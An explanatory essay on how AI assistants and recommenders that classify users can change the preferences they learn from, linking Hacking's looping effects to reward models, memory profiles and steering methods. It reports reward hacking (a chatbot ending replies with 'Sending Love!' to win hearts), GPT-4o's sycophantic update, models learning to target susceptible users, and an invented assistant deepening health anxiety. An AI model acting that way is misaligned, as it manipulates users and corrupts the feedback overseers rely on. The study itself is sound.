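# When AI classification of people changes the preferences the AI is trained to serve

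## What does it mean for an AI system to change the preferences it is trained to serve?

Developers of many AI systems, such as chat assistants and recommender systems, collect users' ratings, clicks and comments to learn what people want and train the next version. The usual method assumes that these preferences already exist and that training only has to find them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this assumption unrealistic because preferences change over time and the AI system can itself contribute to the change. An AI system that does this changes the preferences it is trained to serve.

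Suppose a person asks a chat assistant about a headache, a mole and a blood test in one week. The assistant infers that the user is "anxious about health" and saves this in a note. From then on, it answers any question about the body by first reassuring the user, then going through the possible causes one by one, and finally offering to look at the symptom again the next day. The user finds this comforting and rates the answers highly. A few months later, the user has come to want answers like these. A two-line reply that would have been fine at the start now feels careless, and the user rates it poorly.

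The case is invented, but real systems do keep notes like this. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory about people who donated their data for research. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. Psychological information appeared in 52% of them, including one user's fear of failure about career decisions. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the 80 participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is that it does not store such details unless the user asks. A user profile here means whatever a system has stored or inferred about one person and uses to treat that person differently.

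The user's growing appetite for reassurance also has a basis outside AI. According to the medical centre UT Southwestern, reassurance briefly lowers illness anxiety, which strengthens the drive to seek more reassurance. *Cyberchondria in Older Adults and Its Relationship With Cognitive Fusion* describes compulsive symptom searches online in much the same way. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year self-study of ChatGPT use around panic attacks, lists a stopping point for repeated checking among its design aims. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* treats the idea that chatbots set off this cycle as a hypothesis about mechanism that still lacks direct evidence, so the health-anxious user is a plausible but undocumented case.

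### The loop in five steps

1. The system classifies the person. Classification covers any sorting of people into kinds, from a stated label to a hidden profile. Here the assistant files the user under "anxious about health".
2. The system tells the person the result, or treats the person differently because of it. The user may never see the note. Longer and more soothing answers are enough.
3. The person changes. The user starts to want reassurance about symptoms that would once have passed without a thought.
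4. The person's feedback changes. Soothing answers get a thumbs-up, short ones a thumbs-down, and there are more questions about symptoms.
5. The new feedback updates the system, which now has better grounds than before for the note it started with.

In ordinary personalisation, the assistant only learns how someone likes to be answered, but here the person changes too.

The last step can update either a user's stored profile or the underlying model. A profile can change within a day, and the change affects only that user. Retraining the model takes longer and affects everyone, but one user's ratings have almost no influence on it. The loop reaches the shared model only if the assistant treats many people similarly and they change in similar ways, which is plausible when one assistant serves hundreds of millions of people.

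Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model the later steps mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users pick which of several outputs they like best, the developer retrains the generative model on those picks, and users' preferences drift towards what it now typically produces. They note that earlier work had largely held preferences fixed. Their mathematical model uses one set of preferences for all users and does not sort them into kinds. If sorting were added, the preferences of different groups could drift in different directions.

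This loop combines two older ideas. The philosopher Ian Hacking described looping effects, in which a classification changes the people classified and then has to change with them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave computer scientists the term in its title for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

### How a system learns from people

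Feedback is the choices, ratings, clicks or comments from which a system learns what people want. Some of it comes from paid annotators who compare answers according to written guidelines, and some from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from its chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Feedback is always behaviour like this, from which the system has to infer what people want.

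To make that small amount of feedback usable for training, a developer can build a reward model, a separate model that learns from past feedback to score any output by how much people would prefer it, including outputs that nobody has rated. Meta's team trained theirs on a million examples from real conversations, each marked for whether the reply had received a heart, and it learned to estimate the chance that a new reply would get one. The estimates were good, with a correlation of 0.95 between the average score and the rate of hearts from live users across ten versions of the chatbot. Some reward models also sort users into types and score the same answer differently for each type.

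Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on bulk text into a usable assistant. Developers also train on problems with checkable answers and on synthetic data generated from written principles. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central role, and that most of the datasets capture short-term preferences.

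### What counts as a preference

Preferences here include tastes, such as liking long answers, and values, such as how much weight a person gives to safety over independence. They also include judgments of what makes a good answer, which rating buttons measure most directly.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. These layers can conflict. The health-anxious user wants relief tonight, has the goal of staying well, may have begun to see themselves as having fragile health, and may still value not being ruled by worry. An assistant could change the user's short-term wants without changing their values, and the user might later be annoyed at what they have come to want.

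Beliefs complicate this. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions in a person's "cognitive state", by which they mean anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. A user who comes to believe that headaches often mean tumours will prefer long, careful answers, even though what they ultimately care about hasn't changed. Their ratings would look the same whether their beliefs or their ultimate concerns had changed.

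Experiments also have difficulty separating a changed preference from a corrected belief. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people talk to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. But the people who talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected, so some of the difference is probably due to a corrected belief about what AI can do. It is hard to say how much is due to a new preference.

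### What the loop is easily mistaken for

People's preferences change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that preferences change with age, hunger, scarcity and the conditions in which a generation grows up. A user whose brother has a heart attack will ask more about chest pain whatever the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence by comparison with how the person would have developed had the system done nothing (the no-AI baseline). An induced preference shift is a change in what someone wants that would not have happened without the system.

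Nobody can observe the baseline for a single person, but random assignment can approximate it for groups. In a 28-day trial with 981 people, run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues assigned participants to daily ChatGPT conversations about personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and barely changed in the non-personal group, from 20.2% to 19.0%. Outside events should have affected both groups similarly. The groups started at different levels, which the analysis adjusted for. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it compares different kinds of use and has no comparison group without AI.

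Strategic behaviour is acting differently to be classified or served differently, while one's preferences stay the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of bank customers who alter their financial details to get past a credit model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a patient who seeks the label "high-risk" because it brings preventive treatment. The health-anxious user might not be anxious, and might only have noticed that mentioning worry produces more thorough answers. The profile would then be wrong, but the feedback would still support it. In principle, strategic behaviour can be distinguished from a real change in preferences once the label no longer brings a benefit, because only the strategic user would stop acting differently. Shi and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own short experiments, where participants who did not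 get the partner they had asked for might have answered the next question tactically.

A system can also improve by learning more about someone whose preferences have not changed. *UPSHIFT* (2026) tests whether its method can infer the preferences of 40 simulated users from conversations, with their profiles hidden from the assistant. Because the profiles are fixed, any improvement comes from learning more about the users. With real people, a year of rising ratings could mean that the system learned more about their preferences or that their preferences changed.

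The design of a study can sometimes show whether the person or the AI changed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters over three weeks with either a sycophantic assistant, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. Participants felt more understood as the weeks went on, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant. The assistants kept no memory between conversations, so they cannot have been getting to know the participants. The change was in the participants, although feeling more understood is not yet a changed preference.

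The fourth lookalike is a system that corrupts its reward signal without changing users' preferences. When Meta's team trained a model heavily on heart reactions, it could start ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use a heart to end a chat warmly, so these farewells attracted hearts. Researchers call this reward hacking. The score rises, but users don't want anything new. If users got used to the farewells and missed them once they were gone, however, that would be a preference shift.

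### Why the loop is hard to notice

Developers mostly judge an assistant by whether its predictions about users are right and whether users are satisfied. Both measures can improve while the assistant's classifications are changing what users want. The note "anxious about health" becomes more accurate every month because acting on it makes the user more anxious, and ratings rise because the user is getting what they now want.

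Accuracy is a poor way to detect whether a system has changed people's preferences, because the system influences the outcomes used to test it. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining can, under some conditions, settle on a model that accurately predicts the outcomes that follow from acting on its predictions. Passing accuracy checks therefore doesn't establish that the system's first classification was right when it was made, and later data may no longer show whether it was.

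Satisfaction fails for the simpler reason that the person giving the rating has changed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging does, so it supports her bad habits, and in the end she is content. She would then give it full marks, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

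Good ratings can mislead developers even when there is no proof that users' preferences have changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, then began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. Users' existing liking for agreement is enough to explain the good ratings, so this is evidence that ratings can be a poor measure of a model's quality, not that the model changed users' preferences. The same is true of a finding by Sharma and colleagues in user feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude: conversations with a marked potential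 to distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions got more thumbs-up than the baseline.

Ratings and wants can even move in opposite directions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. At the start, people rated a version built to seek a relationship with the user 11 points more engaging than a colder version on a 100-point scale, but by the end the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about saying goodbye to the AI, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking version, though most of the rise came in the final week. A developer watching the ratings would have seen the novelty wear off but missed the attachment, and a test of a few days would have missed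 both.

### Influence that people want

Influencing people's preferences is not bad in itself. A good teacher changes what a pupil finds interesting, and a therapist may be paid to change what a patient wants. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and public health services deliberately shape preferences, about fairness or smoking for instance, and regard this as part of their job.

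An assistant could treat the health-anxious user the same way. It could answer the question once, say plainly when a symptom needs a doctor, and help the user put up with not checking again. If that worked, the user would come to want fewer such answers. This too would be an induced preference shift, with the same five steps, starting from the same profile note. The ratings might well be worse for the first few weeks, and a system trained on those ratings would learn to go back to reassurance.

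## How can a classification change the people it describes?

Ian Hacking began his work on looping effects in the early 1980s. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006), a lecture looking back on that work, separates two ideas. "Making up people" happens when a new scientific classification creates a new kind of person, in that people start to understand themselves, and to live, in a way that nobody did before. The looping effect can happen with old classifications as well as new ones. Experts study a kind of person, who becomes what Hacking calls a moving target, because the study changes those people and what the experts had learned about them is then no longer quite right.

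### Multiple personality

Hacking's first example was multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seem to switch between separate selves. Around 1970, a few sensational cases attracted attention, and a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. Patients had two or three personalities at first, but Hacking reports that the average was 17 within a decade. Psychiatrists took the higher number into their standard picture of the disorder, and therapists began to draw out more personalities in treatment. They also came to attribute the disorder to forgotten sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients who knew of this theory then recovered such memories.

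Films and books helped spread the pattern. *Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) retells the cases of two famous patients. After a film about Eve, who had three personalities, most new patients had three. The average number per patient rose to about sixteen after a book and a film about Sybil, who had that many.

Most of this evidence concerns symptoms, but the diagnosis also seems to have given people something new to want. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be "split bars", where people with multiple personalities would meet as gay people meet in gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

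The average could have risen to 17 because patients acquired more personalities, or because newly diagnosed patients had more of them than earlier patients did. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2018) distinguishes changes in what a kind's members are like from changes in who belongs to it. Therapists who drew out further personalities were changing existing patients, but we can't tell from the average how much of the rise they caused. The history also lacks a comparison group of similar patients who never heard of the diagnosis.

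Simple counts are ambiguous too. Hacking's essay of the same year in the London Review of Books compares an early London survey, which found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, with American surveys that found 57. Researchers disagreed about whether autism had become more common or whether definitions had widened and doctors had become more alert. If a company saw more of its users land in the group "anxious about health", it would likewise have to ask whether more users had become anxious or whether its system had begun to classify more of them that way.

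Hacking tries to avoid the argument about whether multiple personality was ever real. Believers think people had the condition in 1955 but went undiagnosed, while sceptics think nobody had it even in 1985. Both can accept his more modest claim that multiple personality was not a way to be a person in 1955 but was one in 1985, when people experienced themselves this way and dealt with their families, employers and counsellors accordingly. He makes the same claim about high-functioning autism, although he has no doubt that autistic children existed before doctors had a word for them. So a classification can describe something real and still change how people live with it. The assistant's note could likewise change how the health-anxious user lives with worry, even though they may well have been a worrier before the assistant made it.

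In Hacking's account, a classification changes people only in combination with other things. He lists five elements that act on one another: the classification, the people, institutions, knowledge and experts. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics, annual conferences, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows. By knowledge he means whatever these institutions taught as fact, true or not, such as the claim that 5% of the population had the condition. Experts produced this knowledge, judged it and used it on patients, but they disagreed with one another. When a patient announced that she had multiple personalities, one doctor in Ontario would ask for her health insurance card and say he would treat only the person named on it. Hacking thought that a patient convinced by this doctor would become a very different kind of person from one treated by a doctor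 who believed in the diagnosis.

### Two phases

Laimann divides the looping effect into two phases. In the first, people change because of a label. Sociologists of crime had already described this in labelling theory, which holds, for example, that labelling someone a criminal can contribute to further crimes. Hacking added the second phase, in which people have changed so much that the description no longer fits. Those in charge of the classification notice this and revise either the definition or their beliefs about that kind of person.

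In Hacking's account, as Laimann reports it, schizophrenia went through this loop twice. When psychiatrists introduced the diagnosis, they stressed flat emotions and regarded hearing voices as a minor problem common to many conditions. Because voices carried little weight, many patients told their doctors about them. About thirty years later, when psychiatrists drew up working criteria, they found voices in nearly every patient and made them a major sign of the illness. People then began trying to avoid the diagnosis, so patients stopped reporting voices, and psychiatrists gradually gave them less weight again.

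Some patients may have kept hearing voices but stopped reporting them, and doctors, who knew about the voices only from what patients told them, could not have told the difference. That would be strategic behaviour rather than a change in the illness, but the criteria would have changed either way. Like the doctors, a system that learns from ratings and clicks can revise a classification in response to a change in what people report.

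### What the critics dispute

Hacking had earlier concluded from his cases that the human sciences mostly study "interactive kinds", whose members respond to being classified, while the natural sciences study "indifferent kinds" such as quarks, which stay the same whatever physicists call them. Much of the criticism concerns this distinction.

Cooper (2004) points out in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds* that classification changes plants and animals too. Because the law classifies marijuana as illegal, people grow it in attics and wardrobes, which changes how the plants look. Sheep and pigs have changed because breeders selected the animals that judges had named best in show. The philosopher Muhammad Khalidi, whose argument Laimann summarises, adds the case of dogs. People bred from the tamer wolves, the descendants grew tamer still, and people eventually had to revise the classification,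 first from wolf to dog and later into breeds. Tsou (2025) writes in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* that the classification of marijuana is now in question too, because growers have produced such different plants that botanists disagree about whether cannabis is one species or several.

Hacking's usual reply was that plants and animals are not aware of how they are classified. Cooper accepts that only people react to ideas about themselves, but denies that this makes them fundamentally different. Only bacteria react to antibiotics, yet they are still considered a natural kind. Cooper also doubts that the speed of change sets people apart, since bacteria and viruses mutate very fast.

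By 2006 Hacking himself had rejected the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class, and he thought that "natural kinds" do not form one either. His account of the looping effect still holds, because it never required the effect to be unique to people.

The animal cases also show that treatment can change a kind whose members understand nothing about it, though in a different way. Breeders changed the population by choosing which animals would have offspring, without turning any individual wolf into a dog. A chat assistant could have a similar effect if users who dislike long, soothing answers leave and those who like them stay. The average preference among its users would shift, even though no individual user's preferences had changed.

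Cooper also distinguishes between things that really change and things that only come to be seen differently. A woman who loses weight because of images of ideal beauty has really changed. The first Miss World looks plump in an old photograph today only because viewers' ideas have changed. Cooper argues that Hacking's cases are like the woman who loses weight, since patients with multiple personality really did begin to behave differently. Both kinds of change occur in the case of the health-anxious user. The user has changed, and the ratings of the two-line answer have fallen although the answer itself is the same.

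Tsou's main objection is that Hacking confused looping effects with classificatory feedback, Tsou's term for the effect that labels nearly always have on the people who receive them. For a looping effect to occur, a significant number of people must change in the same way, and by enough that the classification has to change as well. An HIV diagnosis can bring stress and stigma, but these don't alter the virus or the criteria for diagnosing it. Tsou thinks biology also keeps some psychiatric kinds fairly stable. The largest cross-cultural study of depression found the same core signs everywhere, including sadness, joylessness and lack of energy. Other research found that Chinese patients more typically complain of headaches and dizziness, and Western patients of guilt. On Tsou's view, looping may have produced these local differences without changing the core signs.

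If Tsou is right, categories with the least biological basis are the most open to looping. "Prefers long answers" is a good candidate, as are many other things an assistant might record about a user. Tsou's condition that many people must change in the same way is also easier to meet for user profiles than it was in psychiatry, because a change in one person is enough to revise that person's profile, while a manual has to describe thousands of patients.

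### Loops that hold people in place

In the cases that made Hacking's theory famous, the loop is destabilising: people change until the description no longer fits them. Laimann gives as much attention to stabilising loops, in which people come to fit their classification better and the classifiers take this as proof that they were right.

Laimann's example is the history of beliefs about men and women. A society expects the sexes to differ in character and ability and raises children accordingly, and the adults then differ in the expected ways. Scientists observe the differences and report that they are natural, which strengthens the expectations the next generation grows up with. Laimann argues that loops like this can do more harm to knowledge than destabilising ones, because when people stop fitting a description, experts can at least see that something is wrong with it.

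The health-anxious user is in a stabilising loop, so no mismatch ever appears that would prompt anyone to look at the assistant's note again.

Laimann explains such mistakes by separating two things that a single label usually covers: the properties that define the kind, and the social position people come to occupy once others recognise them as members. Being unemployed means having no paid work and being available for it, but it also means living with other people's opinion of the unemployed. A 2015 study that Laimann cites found that this stigma damages health, and noted that earlier research had mostly looked at money, lost routine and lack of company. With the assistant, the first part is whatever worry the user already had, and the second is the months of special treatment that followed the note. Data collected during those months reflect both, so a developer who looks only for traits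 of the user will attribute the effects of the treatment to the user's character.

The effects are also hard to predict. Someone a court has labelled a criminal may decide to obey the law from then on, but employers who turn that person away make crime more tempting. Which effect is stronger can depend on the person's other labels, the place and the decade. Laimann considers this unpredictability, rather than change itself, the real difficulty with kinds of people. The boiling point of water also changes, but chemists can predict how much it changes with pressure.

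One response is that experts only need to learn faster than people change. Laimann attributes this view to the philosopher Ron Mallon and finds it too simple, because keeping up with a change is different from understanding its causes. In an extreme case, a classifier that retrains every week can keep up with its users almost perfectly while nobody at the company knows that it is changing them.

### Must people know the label?

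In his reply about plants and animals, Hacking made awareness essential to looping, but some of his own examples don't require it. Young children and people with severe autism may not know how doctors have classified them. Laimann reports that Hacking suggested the loop can then run through a larger group, such as the family. The parents learn the diagnosis and treat the child differently, and the child responds to the change in their behavior. In a later passage that Tsou quotes, Hacking stated that by interaction he did not mean only a person's self-conscious reaction to a label.

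So awareness of a classification is one of several routes by which it can change people. Laimann, following Mallon, lists three: people may change on purpose, they may change automatically, or their surroundings may change and alter what they do. Users can't deliberately respond to the label itself if they never see their profile, but the profile can still change their surroundings, which include an assistant's answers if they consult it every day.

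In the family case, however, somebody knows the label, whereas a label in a hidden profile may be unknown to everyone, because software both writes the note and acts on it. Kőszeghy (2024) argues in *Mindless Scrolls* that categories like this can still be real social kinds. Philosophers have often held that money and marriage exist only because people collectively recognise them. An airline's website, by contrast, can file a visitor under "frequent flyer" and show higher prices even if the visitor has never heard of the category.

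A hidden category can affect people without changing them. A traveller who is charged more for a ticket because of one may still want the same holiday. For a hidden category to create a feedback loop, the treatment has to alter what the person expects, believes or is used to. A single high fare probably won't do that, but months of reassuring answers to a worried person are more likely to.

Secrecy also prevents people from resisting their classification. Resistance is the last item on Hacking's list of forces that shape kinds of people, and his main example is homosexuality. Doctors had made it a medical category in the late nineteenth century, and gay pride and the movements before it won back control of the classification. They could do this because they knew what the doctors called them. People who don't know their category cannot organise against it or tell the company that it is wrong.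 Hidden profiles should therefore produce more stabilising loops than open ones, if the treatment has any effect. Secrecy is rarely complete, though. Fellows mentions people who deliberately give platforms false information because they know the platforms monitor them.

### When the classifier is a machine

All five of Hacking's elements have some counterpart in a system that sorts its users, but they do not all survive equally well.

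| Element | Counterpart in a machine classifier | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A saved note, a score, or a cluster of users without a name | Automated |
| People | Users, who may not know their category | Remain, with less chance to object |
| Institutions | The company, its app and its training process | Remain, often within a single firm |
| Knowledge | Patterns that a model has learned from data | Expert knowledge is automated; popular knowledge mostly vanishes if the category is hidden |
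| Experts | Engineers who choose the data and the training objective | Vanish from most individual decisions |

The loss of the experts matters most for the second phase. In psychiatry, someone had to notice that patients no longer matched the description and decide whether the mismatch justified a revision. Colleagues could object, as the doctor in Ontario did. Retraining needs no such decision. The model fits whatever the new data contain, giving a change that the system caused the same weight as any other.

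The second phase can also run much faster. The first revision in the schizophrenia case took about thirty years. Multiple personality first drew attention around 1970, and Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* dates its formal recognition to the 1980s. How fast a machine can revise a classification depends on what counts as a revision, and Kőszeghy distinguishes two cases. In an expert system, people write the rules and new data can only move a person from one category to another, whereas in a machine-learning system new data can also change the rules.

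While writing one chapter, Kőszeghy found that Google's advertising system had moved him back and forth between "Married" and "In a Relationship". Either his behaviour or the system's rule for recognising married people might have changed. Only a change in the rule would be the second phase of a loop. The system learns that rule from users who have told Google they are married, so if those users started searching for cats, "Married" could slowly come to mean something like "cat lover". Such a change in meaning usually takes longer than a person's move between categories, which can happen in seconds.

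Fellows argues that AI slows human looping down, partly because large language models are so expensive to retrain that they keep repeating old descriptions after people have fought to change them. Fellows gives the example of the Black Lives Matter movement, which led editors to rewrite older Wikipedia articles about police shootings. A model trained on the earlier text would miss the change. This is a fair point about what a model learns from bulk text, but it applies much less to stored profiles or to later training on users' feedback. An assistant can therefore keep an outdated stereotype of a group even while it updates its profile of one member every day.

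Fellows also argues that it matters who does the labelling. Patients who disliked a diagnosis could argue with their doctor, and sometimes they won. A chatbot acting as a therapist doesn't understand or care what its labels mean, so Fellows expects people to find those labels harder to change. This adds to Hacking's account, in which the labels came from human experts who could be embarrassed. But Fellows also claims that such systems cannot react to people at all, which is wrong for a system that trains on feedback. Such a system can change in response to its users without understanding them, and the change may help keep the label in place.

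Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models participate directly in the loop, both classifying and being classified. People create new kinds such as "AI companion" and "virtual therapist", and the models' behaviour helps shape them. Beyer rests the case on observable behaviour and leaves aside whether the models have minds. This usefully adds a second loop, in which people's ideas of a virtual therapist affect the system while the system's classification of the user affects the user. Whether the model counts as a "direct" participant matters less to the first loop, because a crude score that leads to different treatment could change someone just as a fluent chatbot could.

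*Machines looping me*, published by Bogdan-Andrei Lungu in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025, is the closest of these works to the case of the health-anxious user. According to Babeș-Bolyai University, where Lungu is a doctoral student, the article uses mental health chatbots to show how machine learning can constrain people's identities by reducing them to data profiles. Lungu calls for "de-looping", meaning rules and technical measures that break the cycle. The argument depends on such profiles actually affecting the people they describe, and only experiments on what people do after a machine has labelled them can settle whether they do.

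## Where do systems that learn from feedback sort people into kinds?

The simplest reward model doesn't sort people at all. It learns one score for each answer and applies that score to everyone. Most such models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns choices between pairs into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

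The probability that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. During training, the developer feeds the model many pairs of answers in which someone has picked one, and adjusts the scores to make those picks as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for the person who is choosing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes raters interchangeable, and that when two people disagree, the method treats their disagreement as noise around a shared truth. The method therefore puts all raters in a single kind. *PEBS* (2026) adds that the resulting model fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one.

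The model still settles disagreements between raters by something like a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank answers by how often raters prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 55% of raters rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one third, while the other 45% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer beats the medium one in 55% of comparisons. But the medium answer wins 72.5% of its comparisons overall and the short one only 55%, so the medium answer gets the highest score. An assistant trained this way could still change what people want, but it would push everyone towards the same compromise.

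### Reward models for different kinds of people

To serve both groups of raters, a developer has to separate them. *MoPLEx* (2026) looks for clusters of raters and learns a separate ranking model for each cluster. Other methods infer a hidden user type from a few choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of "human types", each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and estimates a new person's scores from a few comparisons. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the type is a list of numbers inferred from the user's past choices. The reward model uses this list along with the question and the answer, so it can score the same answer differently for two people.

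These types may reflect the method as much as the people. Suppose each person makes one choice, and 60% of all choices favour the short answer. This could mean that there is one type of person who picks short answers 60% of the time, or two equally common types who pick them 80% and 40% of the time, or 100% and 20%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result: choices between pairs are not enough to identify hidden types of rater, and researchers need rankings of three or more answers. Without such rankings, the kinds of people the system finds depend partly on the developer's assumptions.

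These types may also have little effect on what users get. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier, and had them compare four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned a separate representation of each user from the old ratings. People preferred it to a generic model, but it was only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) took several such methods and gave each user the parameters fitted to someone else. The selected answers changed by at most 0.0008 on a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1.

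Sorting users into types can't do much to push their preferences apart if each type gets nearly the same answers. In *PRISM-X*, the larger change affected all users, because training on preferences made both the personalised and the pooled model more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

### Written profiles

According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed assistants mostly personalise in a simpler way, by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation begins. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) gives a sample profile that begins "This user prefers concise, action-oriented responses with minimal hedging."

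A language model usually writes these profiles too. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prints its instructions, which require "stable, general" attributes of the user, each with a confidence score, and exclude the assistant's messages as evidence. This exclusion sensibly stops the model from attributing the assistant's words to the user, but it also hides what the user was responding to. After months of soothing answers, the health-anxious user's requests for reassurance would look like a stable trait.

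The profile may also be wrong from the start. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models a few facts about a user and checked the personalised text they produced. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims about the user had no support in those facts. Inferred notes of this kind can build up in an assistant's memory without the user noticing. The longitudinal trial in *Tailored to you* (2026) left them out.

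Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe a system built at Meta that keeps written notes about each user. Suppose someone asks it for their favourite drink:

1. The agent searches its notes on this user for anything relevant to the request.
2. If it finds nothing, it asks which drink the user prefers and saves the answer before acting.
3. It acts on the notes, for example by bringing a Coke.
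4. If this is wrong, the user corrects it, perhaps by saying that they now like Sprite most. A language model decides whether the correction contains personal information worth keeping.
5. If it does, the model condenses it into a short note. The new note replaces an old one on the same subject, or joins the list if there is none.

If the user doesn't object, the notes stay as they are.

The researchers tested the system on simulated users, then swapped each user's persona for one with different tastes. The full system completed 70.5% of household tasks before the swap and 68.8% after relearning. A version that could ask questions but received no corrections fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory. Its notes had made it so confident that it stopped asking questions. In online shopping tasks, though, the same version still did better after the swap than the agent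 without memory.

Corrections solved the problem here because the simulated users complained when their tastes had moved away from the notes. A person whose tastes have moved towards the notes has no reason to make corrections.

### Steering a model's internal activity

A profile doesn't have to be in words. As a language model writes, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and adding something to these numbers changes what it writes. *UPSHIFT* uses this to personalise answers:

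1. The user has ordinary conversations with the assistant and sometimes asks for changes, such as "make it shorter".
2. For each conversation, the method records the model's internal activity during its first reply and during a reply that follows the user's requests. It subtracts the first from the second.
3. It averages these differences over all of the user's conversations. Changes specific to one topic should mostly cancel out, leaving those the user asks for again and again. The result is a "preference direction", v.
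4. When the user asks something new, the method adds this direction to the activity z at one layer, so that z becomes z + αv. The number α sets the strength, and 0.05 worked best.

The model itself stays the same, and no description of the user appears in the prompt.

Each of the 40 simulated users had 60 conversations with the assistant. Another language model, which knew the users' profiles, then judged answers on ten new topics per user. The best version of the method raised the Elo rating of the smaller of two models from 1364 to 1605. A control experiment with five of the users compared each user's own direction with directions taken from other users. The users' own directions scored only 32 to 105 points higher, so much of the improvement seems to come from changes that would have pleased the other users too.

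Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried steering with real people. They trained an assistant on 1,000 simulated personas, then adjusted its internal activity on the user's own device in response to simple feedback. The 34 participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort over several sessions, though this may be partly because they got used to the assistant.

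Users can, at least in principle, read a written note but not make sense of a preference direction. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show that developers can translate some numerical profiles into plain language. Their method learns a Bradley–Terry model of one person's choices and produces a list of inferences, for example that the person loves emotionally rich films. The person can then confirm or change each one. In two experiments with about 450 people each, these edits could make the model's predictions more accurate, and people preferred the resulting profiles.

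A model can also sort people when nobody has built a profile of them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extracts a model's implicit beliefs about the user from its internal activity during natural conversation. These beliefs could affect how the model treats someone even if its developer never specified any categories. Training on feedback can also produce categories, as when models learn to single out susceptible users.

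### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Some products classify people openly. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the person's stated age, the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general conversation topics to this list. If the model predicts the user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, romantic role play and extreme beauty ideals. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer version.

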